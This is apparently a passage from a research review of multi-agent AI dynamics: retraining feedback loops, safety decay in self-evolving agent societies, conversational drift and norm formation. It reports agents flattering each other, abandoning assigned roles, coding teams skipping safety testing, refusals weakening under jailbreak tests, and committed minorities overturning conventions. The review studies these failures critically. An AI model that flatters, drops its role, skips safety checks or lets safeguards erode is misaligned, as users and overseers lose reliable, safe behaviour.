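Sometimes no stable model exists. In an example that Farina and Perdomo use, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts more than 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome produces the predictions 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. If the developer retrains on all past outcomes instead, the predictions approach 1/2. Farina and Perdomo proved a general version of this for the case where every learner uses a no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A random draw from the whole history of models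 is then stable on average, for any number of learners and any strength of feedback. The latest model may still keep changing, because the guarantee covers only the history as a whole.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the case closest to agents, in which several learners act in an environment that responds to all their policies. It extends two single-agent results to this setting, one for a local form of stability that needs no conditions and one for a global form that holds only under certain conditions.

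### A weak outside signal can be enough

These results mostly treat a model's influence as a disturbance that has to stay small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes instead that outcomes also depend partly on something the model can't change, such as the quality of a video. If f\* is this stable signal and fₜ the current model's prediction, the average outcome is αf\* + βfₜ. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions gives

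fₜ₊₁ = (αf\* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ)

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by β/(1 + δ). In Hardt's example, clicks depend 10% on an item's quality (α = 0.1) and 90% on how the platform ranks it (β = 0.9). With no penalty (δ = 0), the error shrinks by a tenth each round, and the predictions converge to the true quality.

If β is 3, retraining without a penalty diverges. With a penalty of 6, the factor falls to 3/7, and retraining settles at αf\*/4. For α = 1, two videos of quality 8 and 4 get predictions of 2 and 1, which rank the videos correctly but on the wrong scale. If the feedback is stronger for some items than for others, the ranking can change as well.

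An operator could also use the formula to measure feedback from three consecutive versions of a model. If a prediction moves by 1.0 after one retraining and by 0.6 after the next, the factor is 0.6, and the prediction will move another 0.9 in total before it settles. The estimate fails if the environment is changing for other reasons, as it usually is in practice.

### How much real data a loop needs

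Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train on a mixture of real and generated text. Let P\* be the distribution of real text and Pₜ the current model's distribution. If each round's data contain a share a of fresh real text and the rest comes from the current model, a perfect fit gives

Pₜ₊₁ = aP\* + (1 − a)Pₜ

Subtracting P\* from both sides gives

Pₜ₊₁ − P\* = (1 − a)(Pₜ − P\*)

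so after t rounds, the gap is (1 − a)ᵗ of what it was at the start:

| Share of real data | Gap left after 20 rounds | Gap left after 100 rounds | Rounds to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | never |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 50% | 0.0001% | practically 0 | 1 |

The gap still goes to zero if the share shrinks over time, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough to close it, but with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the gap remains forever.

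Keeping old data slows the correction because the old data dilute the new. Suppose the developer starts with one batch of data from a flawed model, adds an equally large batch each round, a tenth of it real, and keeps everything. After 20 rounds, 77% of the gap remains, compared with 12% when the developer trains only on the latest batch. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data prevents collapse, but their original data were sound, so keeping them diluted the errors that came later.

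Hardt's derivation assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Under those assumptions, a loop with no real data stays exactly where it is, so a lack of real data is not enough on its own to make a loop decay. The bell curve narrowed to a spike because each generation learned from a finite sample.

### The argument that an isolated society cannot stay safe

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of agents can't have all three of these properties at once: continuous self-evolution (the agents keep learning from their own interactions), complete isolation (no human input or other outside correction) and safety invariance (the agents stay aligned with human values).

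They represent human safety standards as a distribution π\* over all possible outputs, most of whose probability lies on a set of safe outputs. If Pₜ is the distribution from which the society draws its training data in round t, the departure from safety is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(π\* ‖ Pₜ) = Σ π\*(z) log [π\*(z)/Pₜ(z)]

which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as Pₜ gives too little probability to outputs that π\* favours. In each round, the agents pool their outputs and may filter them by a rule that depends only on their own current state. They draw N samples, and each agent refits itself to them. Isolation means that the next state depends on π\* only through the current state. With Θₜ for the joint state of all agents and 𝒟ₜ for the data, this gives a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before:

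π\* → Θ₀ → 𝒟₁ → Θ₁ → … → 𝒟ₜ → Θₜ

The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then applies:

I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. A photocopy of a photocopy can't contain more information about the original page than the first photocopy.

The inequality that Wang and colleagues use shows only that information about safety can't grow. It doesn't support their conclusion that this information "inevitably decays", because the information may stay constant. It does so in Hardt's closed loop with unlimited data, and in any society that stores an unaltered copy of its initial state, however much the agents learn.

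An agent can have full information about a safety standard and still behave unsafely, for example by always doing the opposite of what the standard requires. Behaviour can also improve without new information. Suppose agents give unsafe answers to 10% of requests, but when they check their answers, they catch nine in ten of the unsafe ones and never reject a safe one. If they train only on the answers that pass, about 1% of the training data is unsafe. Wang and colleagues' set-up allows this kind of internal filter.

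The inequality is also trivial if π\* is a single fixed distribution, as their definition suggests. Mutual information measures how much uncertainty one quantity removes about another, and a fixed quantity has no uncertainty to remove, so both sides are zero in every round. The inequality is informative only if π\* is treated as a random draw from several possible standards. It then limits how well an observer could tell from the agents which standard applies, but it doesn't show whether the agents are moving away from the actual one.

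### Rare behaviours that drop out of the data

The coverage argument is a better reason to expect decay. Let A be a group of outputs that the safety standard requires but that the agents rarely produce. Like the phrase that appears in one text out of a thousand, they may be missing from a sample altogether. With N samples, the chance of this is

(1 − Pₜ(A))ᴺ

When it happens, nothing in that round's data directly maintains the behaviour. Wang and colleagues add a locality assumption: if no sample falls in a neighbourhood of A, the expected probability of A after the update is at most

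(1 − η)Pₜ(A) + r_N

where η is now a fixed fraction between 0 and 1, and r_N is a remainder term. In other words, behaviour that the data don't cover fades. The lost probability may go to unsafe outputs, or to other safe outputs, so that the agents become less varied. The divergence can rise in both cases, although an agent that declines every dangerous request in the same words is repetitive, not dangerous.

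The argument depends mostly on the locality assumption, which Wang and colleagues don't test. The assumption holds for a model that only copies frequencies. In a neural network, different behaviours share weights, so practice at refusing one kind of request may also maintain refusals of another. The assumption also covers only the rounds in which A is missing. Under pure copying, gains in rounds where A happens to become more common offset these losses on average, so its expected frequency doesn't change. A rare behaviour will still probably die out over many rounds, as a rare phrase does.

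The same applies to rare unsafe behaviour. If 1% of a society's outputs are unsafe and the agents only copy outputs in proportion to how often they appear, the unsafe outputs have a 99% chance of eventually disappearing and a 1% chance of taking over. Random loss would usually make agents safer if they start out well aligned.

The argument is most convincing for safe behaviour that agents seldom need. Agents that spend months discussing software may never receive a dangerous request, so their training data contain no refusals. Researchers would need to run experiments to find out whether these agents forget how to refuse.

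### Whether an outside verifier breaks isolation

Among other remedies, Wang and colleagues propose an external verifier, a set of rules or human reviewers that removes unsafe data before each update. Human reviewers end the society's isolation because their judgements bring in new information about π\*. A fixed list of rules is harder to classify. If the list counts as part of the society's initial state, the society is still isolated by the formal definition, yet the list can block the unsafe data it covers. If the list counts as external, a society in "complete isolation" can't use even a fixed list of rules, and few operators would want to run such a system. Unlike human reviewers, who can update their standards, a fixed list can't cover risks that nobody foresaw.

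Experiments that measured capability rather than safety show a similar difference between closed and checked loops. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), closed self-training left accuracy on an external test nearly flat, at about 54%, while independent verification raised it to 99%. The closed system stayed internally consistent throughout, so its consistency was no sign of progress. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) used a built-in program that checked every answer exactly. Self-training improved the model, but the original model overtook the trained one when both had many attempts per problem. These results fit the view that a closed loop can make better use of existing abilities without adding many new ones.

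A verifier that checks each update separately may also miss gradual change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that earns rewards for trusting a familiar collaborator and gradually treats familiarity as authorisation, although the formal permissions never change. If a check accepts any update that lowers a safety score by at most one point from the previous version, 50 updates could lower it by 50 points. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this, at least for the behaviour the score measures.

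### Two closed systems built on Qwen3-8B

Wang and colleagues also ran two self-evolving systems for 20 rounds each, with agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model. In the reinforcement-learning system, a questioner agent wrote questions to train a solver agent, and the system used the solver's results to update the questioner. In the memory-based system, one agent per round discussed a topic with all the others, and the system stored a summary in memory. Their other evidence consists of posts from Moltbook, a public network of agents.

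After each round, the researchers tested the agents' resistance to attack with 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset. An automated method called GCG added text to the requests to make the agents comply. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether each attack had succeeded, and a second score measured how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions that include common misconceptions. They averaged all results over the agents.

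Both systems got worse on both tests. In the reinforcement-learning system, harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1, the attack success rate increased steadily and truthfulness fell. The memory-based system lost resistance to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell more steeply.

A starting score of 3.6 means the agents already gave quite harmful answers under attack, so the experiment didn't test whether a safe society stays safe. The attack test also used only 50 requests, so a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A steady trend over 20 rounds is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference, but Wang and colleagues describe no repeated runs or error bars.

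Wang and colleagues don't describe a control either. Reinforcement learning might weaken refusals whether the questions come from another agent or from people. Attributing the decline to isolation would require comparing the first system with a copy trained for as many steps on outside questions, and the memory-based system with agents that have equally long but neutral memories. The first system may not have been isolated at all. It follows the Dr. Zero framework, which was designed for agents that search for information, and Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they disabled the search.

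The experiments don't test the theory closely, because neither system, as described, refits its agents to samples of their pooled outputs. They are evidence that two particular systems deteriorated, but they are far from an impossibility result. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) found reports of declining safety in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflows. For example, the unsafe completion rate of SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Yet the survey treats it as an open question whether a loop without human input can preserve a safety property.

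## Experiments on drift when agents talk but are not retrained

Agents can drift even if nobody changes their weights. The simplest way to study this is a transmission chain, in which one agent rewrites a text, the next agent rewrites the result, and so on.

### Passing a text down a chain

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six now-outdated models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. Each chain began with one of 20 human-written texts. Every agent in a chain received the same instruction, either to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers tracked the texts' toxicity (how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful), positivity, length and difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader would need).

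To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line across the chains:

final value = I + s × initial value

If every further 50 steps had the same effect, the values would approach I/(1 − s), the estimated position of the attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 6 and s is 0.4, a text that starts at difficulty 5 ends at 8, and one that starts at 20 ends at 14. Both move towards 10, and the strength is 0.6.

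Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell to almost zero very quickly. More open-ended instructions also produced stronger attractors, with "continue" producing the strongest, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but this is weak evidence because random changes on a bounded scale are enough to push s below 1. A straight line also allows only one attractor, whereas the positivity of Llama 3's texts split into two groups, much like the coin-flip chains that Zhu and Griffiths ran to study iterated learning.

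The clearer result is that single-turn tests can miss changes that appear later in a chain. Perez and colleagues compared the texts after the first step with those after later steps, and in most cases the difference became statistically significant as the chain went on. The ranking of models could also reverse. When agents took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. A developer who compared only the toxicity of first outputs would have picked the worse model for a chain.

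### From debate to mutual praise

In a conversation, unlike in a chain, agents keep replying to each other and the history builds up. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of agents debate 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns, with one agent arguing for a position and the other against it. The two agents used either the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play). The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1.

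The debates became much friendlier, according to an LLM judge. The average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, while the share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%. The agents also relied less on evidence and logic. In one debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up repeatedly thanking each other and adding almost no arguments.

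Only some of the models became more flattering. Flattery scores rose from about 0.35 to 0.53 for GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5. They fell for Nemotron, Claude Haiku and Grok, with Grok's dropping from 0.35 to 0.15. The average across all six models hardly changed. Claude Haiku increasingly commented on the conversation itself, for example by asking whether the agents had really tested their consensus. Its partners then started doing the same.

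An agent can also adopt a friendlier tone without changing its position. After each turn, the agents answered a questionnaire about the topic. In mixed play, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to move towards neutral answers, but Grok kept its strong stance throughout.

Ko and Geiping argue that each model has its own attractor. They converted every message into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and compared where the self-play conversations ended. For each model A, they divided the average squared distance between A's endpoints and those of its nearest rival B by the spread of A's own endpoints. They interpret a score above 1 as separation, and all the models scored between 1.5 and 4.1. However, the score can never fall below 1, because it equals

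1 + (average squared distance of B's endpoints from A's centre) / (spread of A's endpoints)

Two models with identical endpoints would score 2. Endpoints from the same model clustered more than chance would explain, which is better evidence, although the clustering was weak. Repeated runs also ended in similar regions, as did conversations in which neither agent had a position to defend.

An attractor should also make conversations that start on different topics more alike. This happened for three of the eight models in this comparison, but for the other five the conversations became less alike. It might be more accurate to say that each model develops a recognisable style than that its conversations converge.

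In mixed play, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved towards its partner. If s_A and s_B are the two models' self-play endpoints and m is where A ends when it talks to B, the pull on A is

α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

A value of 0 means A did not move towards its partner, and 1 means it moved the full distance. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, though the latter had only one partner. Some pull would appear by chance, because if A's self-play endpoint happened to be unusually far from B's, a second conversation with any partner would probably end closer to B. Running self-play twice would show how large this effect is.

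Agents with practical jobs can drift too. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations in which agents negotiated transactions or gave advice. Some agents dropped their assigned role and began mirroring their partner, as if a buyer had started arguing for the seller. This happened in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and domain, and typically after seven or more turns. Requiring structured responses reduced the rate to 9%. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one possible cause, which is that the original instructions make up a smaller share of the context as a conversation grows. Several kinds of drift can also happen at once. In a ten-agent conversation from *Drift No More* (2026), the agent responsible for memory began answering users at turn 47, while the planner was using a budget figure that was 12 turns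 out of date.

### Debates that lose the right answer

Developers often make agents debate because they expect discussion to improve the answer. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Focused*, tested whether long debates instead make it worse, which they call problem drift. Three agents based on Llama 3.1 70B, each with a different expert persona, discussed a task for seven rounds and voted on a solution after each one. If M(r) is the quality of the solution after round r, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change in that round is

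FOCUS(r) = M(r) − M(r − 1)

A debate drifts if these changes add up to a negative number over one or more rounds. It recovers if the quality later returns to its earlier level. For seven of the ten tasks, the results were:

| Task | Drifted at some point | Worse at the end | Better at the end | Share of drifting debates that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 89% | 70% | 27% | 20% |
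| Translation | 76% | 70% | 13% | 9% |
| Summarising | 75% | 54% | 38% | 19% |
| Following instructions | 21% | 12% | 6% | 45% |
| Filling in missing words | 15% | 9% | 7% | 39% |
| Algebra problems | 8% | 5% | 4% | 39% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 7% | 6% | 4% | 19% |

The writing tasks differ from the others partly because of how they are scored. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, so rewording the explanation doesn't change the score. The writing tasks use a continuous measure of similarity to a reference text, so almost any edit changes the score. If each of the six changes between seven rounds were equally likely to be up or down, 98% of debates would contain at least one drop. Comparing the start with the end is more informative. On all ten tasks, more debates got worse than got better, although on algebra the difference was tiny.

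On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the largest loss came in the second round, so the drift wasn't accelerating. The figures don't include a paired control, such as a single agent that revises its own answer seven times, so it's possible that repeated revision causes most of the loss and the other agents contribute little.

Eight human experts examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates. They found a lack of progress in 35%, low-quality feedback in 26% and a lack of clarity in 25%, and some debates fell into more than one category. Typically, the agents kept proposing small, unnecessary changes after they had agreed. In 29 excerpts, the experts saw none of the listed errors. They didn't assess debates that stayed on track, so it isn't clear how often the same faults occur in those.

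Becker and colleagues then tried to detect drift without knowing the correct answers, using an LLM judge that compared each solution with the previous one. On MMLU-Pro, the judge caught 57% of drift cases, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. Its overall accuracy was 91%. These figures imply that only about 2% of the turns it checked had drifted, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 98% of the time.

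Becker and colleagues had more success with mitigation. When a debate drifted, a fourth agent gave the others feedback on what was going wrong. They report that this prevented 31% of drift cases, a figure they attribute to weaker agents. With Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, the feedback reduced drifting debates from 49 to about 40 out of 373, or by 19%. Simply regenerating the bad turn reduced them by 27%. In this test, the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to intervene, but an operator wouldn't normally have those answers.

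### Agents that never adopted their assigned values

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) found very little drift, whereas the experiments above suggest that it is common. They based about 1,200 agents on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each agent received a demographic profile, a communication style and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (a focus on economic and physical security) to self-expression.

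The agents discussed 15 topics, such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers, in about 3,900 conversations. Each agent took part in about six, with a different partner each time. After every conversation, the software stored a summary of what had happened and how it might have affected the agent's values, then included this memory in later prompts.

Atif and colleagues distinguish instantiation, which is whether an agent expresses its assigned values when it first starts talking, from retention, which is whether it keeps expressing the same values afterwards. An LLM judge rated each agent's values in its first two conversations and then over its whole history. The strict rule counted a match only if the agent leaned clearly towards its assigned side, while the lenient rule also counted a balanced position.

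| Model | Failed at the start (strict) | Failed at the start (lenient) | Drifted later (strict) | Drifted later (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 48% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 53% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 68% | 63% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Without the first measurement, the initial failures would have looked like drift. The total departure from an agent's instructions has two parts:

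final − assigned = (initial − assigned) + (final − initial)

Here (initial − assigned) is the failure of instantiation, and (final − initial) is the drift. Suppose two agents are assigned +2 on a scale from −2 (strongly traditional) to +2 (strongly secular). One is at −1 in its first conversation and stays there. The other starts at +2 and gradually moves to −1. An evaluator who compares only the instructions and the last conversation would see a three-point shift in both cases. But clearing the memory could help only the agent that moved, because the other would start again at −1.

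In Atif and colleagues' results with Gemini, the share of agents with traditional and survival values was 10% in the assigned profiles and 37% in the final ones. Under 4% of the agents drifted, so most of this 27-point difference must already have been there in the first two conversations. Comparing only the assigned and final profiles could wrongly suggest that the society had moved strongly in one direction.

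Agents with a persuasive communication style had three to five times the odds of departing from their assigned values at the start. Removing the demographic details seemed to help. Under the strict rule, the share of GPT-4o agents that expressed their assigned values rose from 44% to 71%. However, this test used only 82 agents, chosen to cover all the value combinations evenly, so some of the improvement could come from the different mix of profiles.

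The low drift rates may also be underestimates. Two conversations contain about 19 turns on average, and Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents lose their roles after seven or more. An agent that changed quickly during its first conversation would therefore count as a failure of instantiation rather than as drift. The later measurement also covers the whole history, including the first two conversations, which dilutes any change. A questionnaire before the first message and a separate rating of the last conversation would address both problems.

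The judge could also be wrong. If it consistently misclassifies talk about pensions and wages as survival values, it will record many failures at the start and little change later. Atif and colleagues checked it against two human annotators on 40 conversations and found moderate agreement, and they treat their percentages as approximate. The gap between over half and under 7% is large enough that the main conclusion probably holds despite some error. That conclusion applies to a series of short conversations, but not necessarily to one very long one.

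### Why teams check less than single agents

A group can also behave differently from a single agent without any drift. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more. Catching enough cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, for an average of $1,445.

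A single agent did the whole job in one condition. In the other, a manager agent divided it among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. In a second task, the agents had to recommend news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams' safety scores were:

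| Model | Sepsis: cases caught | News: recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well its model does alone or how the team does on a different task.

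Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. An LLM judge read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often, even though they had nine agents who could have done so. Coders tended to finish their own part and leave the rest alone, which is reasonable for someone with a narrow assignment but left nobody responsible for the whole program.

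If this explains the gap, teams and single agents that do the same amount of testing, noticing and fixing should get similar scores. On the sepsis task, the single agents' average advantage across the five models fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, which therefore accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which wasn't statistically significant. The researchers assigned the team structure at random, but not the testing, so the 84% doesn't prove cause and effect. The judge also had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its ratings, although it had to support them with quotations.

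Having agents review one another's code didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible didn't either. The most reliable solution was to make one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. The document alone didn't lead to more testing, but it seemed to make the coders more cautious.

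None of this requires the agents to change over time. Srinivasan and colleagues compared finished projects, and a new team could have the same problem on its first project. But if an operator tests a model alone and then deploys it in a team, the drop in safety could easily look like drift. To distinguish this drop from drift, the operator would need to test a newly assembled team and use that result as the baseline.

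## Experiments on how norms and conventions form among agents

Agents that work together for a long time can develop shared rules, such as a standard way of naming files or a habit of ignoring other agents that skip a check. Evaluators need to decide what counts as a norm before they can measure norms.

### What counts as a norm

Older research on multi-agent systems, mostly with simple programmed agents, treats a norm as having emerged once a fixed share of the population behaves the same way. Researchers have set this share anywhere from 35% to 100%, according to Anagnou and Salge's *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026). If six of ten agents start every message with a summary, the group has a norm under the 35% threshold but not under the 100% threshold.

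Agents can also behave alike without a norm. Anagnou and Salge borrow the example of animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same water source. Similarly, ten copies of one model may all write summaries because each would do so alone.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) instead treats norms as equilibria in a group that penalises violations. In an equilibrium, no member gains by changing its behaviour while the others keep to theirs. An evaluator would have to watch how agents treat another agent that leaves out the summary. If every agent complies, there are no violations to observe, so the evaluator may have to add an agent that breaks the rule on purpose.

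Anagnou and Salge object that many definitions of norms presuppose human psychology, such as shared intentions, which language models may not have. They also argue that head counts suit agents whose learning mechanism the experimenter designed, but not language models, whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. They propose three tests that look only at behaviour:

1. Does the behaviour become more uniform across the group?
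2. Does the uniformity disappear when agents can no longer reward or punish one another? (If it persists, it still counts if the group enforced it earlier.)
3. Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different behaviours?

The last test excludes cases such as the race for speed among trading firms. Firms lose profits if they are slower than their rivals, so the pressure is social, but every market ends up as fast as technology allows.

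| Definition | What an evaluator would record |
|---|---|
| Adoption threshold | The share of agents that show the behaviour in each round |
| Equilibrium upheld by sanctions | How agents treat those that follow the pattern and those that break it |
| Anagnou and Salge's tests | The variation between agents over time, the effect of removing rewards and punishments, and the outcome of many repeated runs |

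Anagnou and Salge's definition of a norm requires outcomes to differ between groups, which is debatable. If every group of agents came to punish members that report mistakes to the operator, this wouldn't be a norm by their definition, but it would be more worrying than a rule that appeared in only some groups. An evaluator should record how often each outcome occurs, whether or not it counts as a norm.

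### The naming game

Researchers often study conventions with the naming game, in which agents try to agree on a name without any central coordination. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents:

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. The order of the list is random each time.
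3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
4. Each agent stores both choices and the result in its memory, which holds its last five interactions.
5. The software picks another pair.

The researchers asked each agent to maximise its own points and didn't mention that it belonged to a larger group. All the agents in a group used the same model, either Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are all old by now.

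Every group came to use a single letter, whereas agents choosing at random would match 10% of the time. Groups reached consensus by population round 15 with every model except Llama 2, which was slower. A population round includes more interactions in larger groups. Groups also reached consensus with up to 200 agents and with lists of up to 26 names.

Anagnou and Salge count the result as a norm because agents can affect one another's scores and different runs settle on different letters. But the game automatically penalizes mismatches, and no agent decides to punish another, so the result is closer to a convention, like driving on the left, than to a rule that members enforce.

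### How unbiased agents form a biased group

Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, and measured how a Llama 3.1 agent chose after different experiences:

| What the agent remembers | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| One interaction, averaged over possible histories | 48.7% |
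| Two interactions, averaged over possible histories | 56.3% |
| Chose M and met Q, then chose Q and met M | 84.8% |
| Chose Q and met M, then chose M and met Q | 54.9% |

The first two results are statistically indistinguishable from 50%. After a match, the agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. The bias appeared after two interactions. The last two rows are mirror images, so their percentages would add up to 100% if the agent had no preference between the letters. They add up to about 140%. Agents that had failed twice account for roughly four-fifths of the overall bias towards M.

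From then on, the bias reinforces itself, as in the refund example. Agents that lean towards M are more likely to match on M, and these successes lead them and their partners to choose M again.

Single agents lack this collective bias only when their memory is empty, although it is often described as absent from them altogether. An evaluator could detect the bias by giving one agent a set of invented histories. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) did something similar on a larger scale by extracting each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory. They used these probabilities to simulate large groups with little compute, and the simulations closely matched games with real models.

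In experiments with four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", interaction could amplify or reverse a single agent's preference, or create one where there was none. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups based on Qwen and Phi chose "her", while groups based on GPT-4o and Llama chose "his", even though the single agents had nearly identical tendencies.

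Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest groups shown and every run in the largest. Above a certain size, every group that reached consensus chose the same word. This size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Anagnou and Salge note that, by their definition, the same convention can therefore be a norm in a small group but not in a large one.

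Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains why small groups are less predictable. In his model, each agent has a probability of using each name. When it hears a name, it updates by the rule

new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × name heard

where α is how strongly it adapts. Suppose α is 0.2 and a listener is equally likely to say "Cat" or "Dog". If it hears "Cat", its probability of saying "Cat" rises to 60%, although the speaker may have picked the word at random. The listener then passes this accident on. In a small group, a few such accidents can decide the outcome. In a large one, they mostly cancel out, and even a weak shared preference decides.

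Tanaka tested GPT-4o agents that received no points for matching. Groups of eight agreed on "Cat" in some runs and "Dog" in others, but groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". A developer who tested only groups of eight might therefore wrongly expect the choice of 800 deployed agents to be random.

A single run provides little evidence about bias in either case, because agents can reach full agreement by chance. If two names were equally likely to win, ten runs would all end with the same name only 0.2% of the time.

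### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how stable a convention was. They filled every agent's memory with one letter and added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter. The critical mass, the smallest minority that makes the whole group switch, was about 25% in earlier experiments with people.

In groups of language models, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%. The low figure was a single agent in Llama 3 groups of 48, and the high one was 16 agents, a majority, in Llama 2 groups of 24. Conventions that groups tended to choose anyway were harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter even without any committed agents.

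For most of the models, the group had to switch within 30 population rounds, so a minority that needed longer counted as too small. This time limit could matter in practice. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple agents that copied the majority around them, while a minority of committed agents moved about. In most set-ups, the minority eventually converted everyone. Those agents weren't language models, but the result is a reason to report how long a convention lasted as well as the critical mass.

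These experiments with language models also let every agent meet every other, which is unusual in real systems. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks, using the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had extracted. On the network with the most uneven distribution of contacts, the median critical mass was:

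| Where the committed agents were | Share of the group needed |
|---|---|
| At the best-connected positions | 3% |
| At random positions | 16% |
| At the least-connected positions | 35% |

An attacker able to choose targets would therefore need about 300 agents instead of 1,600. For most models, networked groups were also easier to overturn than fully mixed ones, so a test in which every agent talks to every other can make a system look more robust than it is.

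The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. In one of the two exceptions, groups of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always chose "she" when fully mixed, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four contacts.

### Do the agents just recognise the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that conventions in the naming game form spontaneously. They object that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options after a match, which makes agreement trivial. Their main objection is that the models' training data describes such games, so the models may be reproducing the published result.

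Researchers gave 14 models the rules of a game and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory. Most identified it as a coordination game and correctly stated that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the whole game would converge.

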